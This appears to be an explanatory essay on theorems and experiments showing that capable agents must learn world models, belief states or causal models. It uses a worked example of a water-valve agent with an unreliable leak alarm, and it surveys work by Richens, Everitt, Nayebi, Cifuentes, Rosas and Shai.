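The paper's agent lives in a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, where it can get from any state to any other. It always knows which state the world is in. A basic goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, either now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can be combined into a sequence, and the agent may have a choice of sequences. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of basic goals in its longest sequence.

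The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 10%, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The robot's choice already reveals something. If it goes looking for an engineer, its chances are presumably better that way than if it attempts the repair. Richens and colleagues turn choices like this into a measurement. Suppose a crew fixes a leaking valve 90% of the time, and somebody wants to find out whether the water agent's behaviour reflects this. They give it a goal with two options. It can press button A and then have at most r of the next ten repairs succeed, or press button B and then have more than r succeed. It should press the button for the likelier outcome:

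| r | A: at most r succeed | B: more than r succeed | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7% | 93% | B |
| 8 | 26% | 74% | B |
| 9 | 65% | 35% | A |

The agent switches from B to A when r reaches 9, which gives an estimate of (9 − 0.5)/10, or 85%. With 100 repairs, it switches at 90 and the estimate is 89.5%. An agent with a failure rate of 30% might switch at 89 or 91 instead, because the two options are nearly equal there. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers all the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

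If P is the true probability of a transition, the theorem guarantees that

error ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the valve, this gives the following limits, in percentage points:

| Goal depth | Failure rate | Error for "a repair works" (90%) | Error for "a tight valve starts to leak" (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 10% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 101 | 90% | 13 | 4.4 |
| 10,001 | 10% | 0.45 | 0.15 |
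| 10,001 | 90% | 1.3 | 0.44 |

Even an agent that performs badly must have learned a lot about repairs if its goals are deep enough. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. At depth 101, the possible error in the estimated chance of a new leak is larger than the 1% chance itself, so the bound allows for an agent that treats leaks as impossible. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one with a limited goal depth, may not have to learn some unlikely transitions, which may be the ones that matter to a designer worried about rare disasters.

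Brooks is right about agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent would repair a leaking valve whether repairs worked 90% or 60% of the time, as long as waiting was worse. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for these immediate goals, its choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. In this version, the agent chooses between a run of successes and a run of failures. For the valve, it should prefer 21 successful repairs in a row (10.9%) to a single failure (10%), but prefer the failure to 22 successes in a row (9.8%). Those two choices show that the success rate is between 89.7% and 90.1%.

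The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents at each level of experience. The average errors in the recovered probabilities were:

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error, but only up to a point. With 100 combinations of state and action, 10,000 steps allow about 100 tries of each. An estimate of a 20% chance from 100 tries is typically off by about three percentage points, so most of the error that remains at depth 600 probably comes from the agents' imperfect knowledge of their environment rather than from the method.

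At every level of experience, the agents did as badly as possible on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked because their average performance was good. But these agents planned with an explicit model learned from exploration, so the experiment is evidence that the method can recover a model the agent already has. Only the theorem supports the claim that an agent built without such a model would have to acquire the same information.

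Even then, the information might be present only in the pattern of the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses a model to plan, or that it knows the probabilities in any deeper sense. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent with a single job, which can follow a good routine for that job without knowing anything else.

### When the agent cannot see the state

The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state of the world. Under that assumption, the water agent would always know whether the valve was leaking, and there would be no difference between the event and the reading. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent with partial observations would have to learn about latent variables.

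The method also requires its user to know the agent's goal, which is harder when the sensor is unreliable. Suppose the agent judges a repair by whether the alarm is silent afterwards. A successful repair is followed by silence 95% of the time and a failed one 5% of the time, so 86% of repairs will seem to work. With 100 repairs, the agent will switch buttons at 86 instead of 90. An engineer who sees this can't tell whether the agent underestimates the crew or has a goal about the alarm. To ask the agent about leaks, the engineer first has to give it a goal about leaks, which brings back the problem of ontology identification.

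*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents with imperfect sensors. It also covers agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between buttons A and B would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet we could infer nothing from its choices.

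Cifuentes's result holds even if the agent is blind, receiving the same reading in every state. After pressing its button, the agent can act at random. Sooner or later it will happen to send the crew when the valve is leaking, and this will recur until there have been enough repairs. Its chance of success therefore doesn't depend on its readings. Only the choice of button requires knowledge, and that choice again reveals the success rate of repairs.

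Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive", but the theorem's assumptions explain it. The goals concern the valve's true state, and the theorem assumes an agent that is already good at achieving them. A blind agent couldn't have learned this from its own readings, so its designer or some other source must have supplied the knowledge. Acting at random is a good strategy only because the goals have no deadline, and Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delay were penalized. The method recovers how the valve behaves but not the sensor model. He adds that if the goals are about readings instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world at all.

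Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, starts from readings and asks what an agent has to remember. His tests are bets. The agent follows a fixed sequence of actions and bets beforehand on whether the readings will fall in a certain set. For the valve, the bet could be on whether the next check will bring an alarm:

| Last two readings | Probability of an alarm at the next check | Better bet |
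|---|---|---|
| No alarm, then alarm | 21% | No alarm |
| Alarm, then alarm | 77% | Alarm |

The latest reading is the same in both rows, so an agent that remembered only that reading would have to bet the same way in both cases and would do badly in one of them. After two alarms, the right bet wins 77% of the time and the wrong one 23%, so an agent that always made the wrong bet would lose about 70% of its possible success. If its loss is 5%, it can make the wrong bet only about 7% of the time. An agent with a low average loss must therefore distinguish histories that require different bets, and for this it needs something like a belief state. Nayebi's result, unlike that of Richens and colleagues, requires the agent to do well only on average over the tests.

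Here the agent must keep track of a set of predictions about readings. Nayebi points out that different hidden dynamics can produce the same observable behaviour, so good performance doesn't reveal the true transition probabilities when the agent's observations are partial. He also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states if none of its goals depends on the difference.

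### Agents that cope with a changed sensor

An earlier theorem is more useful for understanding an agent with an unreliable sensor. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that sees only part of its environment and makes one decision. They assume it still chooses well after changes to the environment, including changes to variables it can't see. A change may fix a variable at some value or transform it by a rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, and it may be applied only some of the time.

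In one of their examples, which has the same structure as the valve and its alarm, the agent has to guess a label from features that the label causes. If the agent chooses optimally under all such changes to the features and the label, one can deduce from its choices the probability of each label, the probability of the features given the label, and which causes which. When the label is a leak and the feature is an alarm, these are the prior probability of a leak, a model of the sensor, and a causal arrow from the leak to the alarm.

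For example, with the valve's earlier costs of 20 for a repair and 100 for an unrepaired leak, repairing is worthwhile when the probability of a leak is above 20%. Suppose the leak rate changes and the agent knows the new rate. After an alarm, an optimal agent will repair the valve once the leak rate passes 1.3%, because the alarm's likelihood ratio of 19 raises a 1.3% probability of a leak to 20%. After silence, it will repair the valve only once the rate passes 82.6%. An observer who finds these two thresholds can calculate the likelihood ratios, 19 and 1/19, and from them the sensor's hit rate of 95% and false-alarm rate of 5%.

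Changes to the sensor show whether the leak causes the alarm or the alarm causes the leak. If 5% of checks find a leak, an alarm from a working sensor makes a leak 50% likely, and the agent should send the crew. If somebody has jammed the alarm on, it is no evidence of a leak, and the agent should leave the valve alone, at an expected cost of 5. An agent that still sent the crew would incur a cost of 20 per check. To avoid this, the agent has to treat the alarm as an effect of the leak and recognise that forcing the alarm to sound doesn't make the valve leak.

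Richens and Everitt prove this for "almost all" decision problems. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes the spread of the outcome but not its average. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may lack weak causal links. When the agent's losses are small, the model's errors grow in proportion to them. Conversely, an accurate enough causal model is enough to make good decisions after such changes.

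This conclusion is stronger than the one about many goals, because coping with changes to the environment requires more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can optimally pursue any of the goals they consider without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. If a leak and an alarm always appeared in the same step, the transition probabilities would usually be consistent with either one causing the other.

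The theorem has two restrictions that matter for unreliable sensors. In the basic version, the agent knows which change has occurred. An agent that doesn't know the alarm is jammed has to detect the jamming, and so faces the difficulties of surprise-based fault detection. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment in any way that matters for its payoff, which rules out an agent that can unplug its own sensor. A good causal model also doesn't ensure that an agent has the right goal.

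Training can approximate these conditions by varying the sensors while keeping the job the same, much as using many cameras and users could vary how a strawberry leads to a label. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, a generalist agent may operate through robots with different sensors and actuators, or through software with different interfaces and tools. An agent that must find leaks with a microphone one day and a pressure gauge the next has a practical reason to keep its knowledge of valves separate from its knowledge of any one sensor.

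### Different worlds behind the same readings

*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how far a world model can be simplified without changing anything the agent could notice. Simpler models would make it easier to test AI agents in simulation before release, which is safer than testing them in the real world, but detailed simulations take a lot of computation. The title refers to the thought experiment in which a computer feeds signals to a brain in a vat, and the brain can't tell that its world is fake.

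They define the agent's interface as the probabilities of all its possible readings for every sequence of actions. Any set of hidden states that produces those probabilities counts as a world model for the interface. Even the full history of actions and readings qualifies, although it represents nothing beyond those actions and readings.

The water agent could be in either of two worlds. In one, the valve starts to leak at 1% of checks, the leak sets off the alarm 95% of the time, and a crew fixes nine leaks in ten. In the other, the valve never leaks, but the sensor develops a fault at 1% of checks, which raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to 95%, and a crew fixes nine faults in ten. The two worlds have the same interface, so an agent that has only the alarm and the crew can never find out which one it is in. A simulation of either world would predict the agent's behavior equally well.

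A world model can be made smaller by merging states that behave alike. Two states can merge if, whatever the agent does, they give the same probabilities for the next reading and the same probabilities of moving to each merged group. Suppose some leaks only wet the ground and others let sewage into the drinking water. If both kinds set off the alarm equally often and respond equally well to repairs, they merge into one state. The smaller model predicts the agent's readings equally well, but it no longer distinguishes the leaks that contaminate drinking water from those that don't.

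This matters for Rosas and colleagues' own application, because a tester who used the smaller model could predict exactly how often the agent would send a crew, but not whether its decisions had made anyone ill. The tester needs to keep every variable that determines how harmful an outcome is, including those the agent never observes. The smaller model does keep a distinction that affects a reward the agent receives, because Rosas and colleagues allow the reward to be part of the reading.

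Merging doesn't always produce the smallest possible model. Rosas and colleagues show that allowing negative "probabilities" for hidden states can sometimes reduce the number of states further. The resulting model still gives the correct probabilities for the readings, but nobody can simulate its hidden states step by step or interpret them. Other models run backwards from a bad outcome to its likely origins, which makes them useful for investigating accidents, but they exist only under certain conditions. A designer therefore has to choose between a small model, a readable one and one that can trace causes.

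An agent can also build a model by grouping together any of its histories that lead to the same predictions for every future sequence of actions. This model, called the ε-transducer, is the smallest that uses only information from the agent's past, but it can still be larger than the world that produces the readings. The valve has two states, leaking and tight, but the agent needs a separate state for each distinct belief, such as 16% after one alarm and 79% after two. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging the redundant states of any predictive model of an interface produces the same ε-transducer.

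The world with leaks and the world with sensor faults have the same ε-transducer, which limits what training on readings can produce. An agent that predicts its readings perfectly may end up with the same model in either world. That model will contain a number that rises after an alarm and falls after silence, and the number could be the probability of either a leak or a faulty sensor.

### Beliefs inside trained networks

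In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues reported that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, represent belief states linearly when trained on hidden Markov processes. A hidden Markov process has a hidden state that changes at random and produces a visible symbol at each step, like the valve and its alarm if there were no crew to send. "Linearly" means that a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network gives the probability of each hidden state. According to Rosas and colleagues, the ε-transducer generalises this structure, since it also covers agents whose actions affect what they observe.

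The discovery fits Nayebi's argument that good prediction requires something like a belief state. It is weaker evidence that a network separates events from readings, because the researchers knew which process had produced the data and therefore which hidden states to look for. Suppose a network trained on the valve's alarms contained a number representing the probability of a hidden state. Researchers would interpret that same number as the probability of a leak or of a sensor fault, depending on which they believed had caused the alarms.

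Richens and colleagues raise a related concern about searching for world models inside networks. Researchers often train a small additional program, called a probe, to translate a network's activity into states of the world. It can then be unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe or shared between them. Their method avoids this problem because it needs only the agent's choices, but it works only if the agent is competent at the goals in question. Examining the network's activity might reveal knowledge that a poor planner fails to act on.

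The switching points from the valve example suggest a behavioural test that doesn't require looking inside the system. A researcher could give a language-model agent a tool with known error rates, vary how common the event is, and record when the agent starts to act on the tool's reports. With the valve's costs and error rates, the agent should start acting on alarms at a leak rate of 1.3%. An agent that treated the tool as infallible would send a crew after every alarm, even at a leak rate of 0.1%, where an alarm means only a 1.9% chance of a leak. The researcher could then jam the tool, tell the agent, and check whether it stops acting on the tool's reports. Jamming the tool without telling the agent would test whether the agent can detect the fault itself.

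A designer who doesn't want to rely on training to produce a belief state can supply one as a separate component. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) proposes this for language models that plan with incomplete information. The component performs the Bayes filter's calculation, but exact planning on the resulting beliefs is intractable in general, and no algorithm can solve every case for plans of unlimited length. The standard approximate planners listed in the paper also need the transition probabilities and the sensor model, or a simulator that contains them. For the water agent, the designer would still have to measure how often the alarm sounds when the valve leaks, or find a way for the agent to learn this from something other than the alarm.
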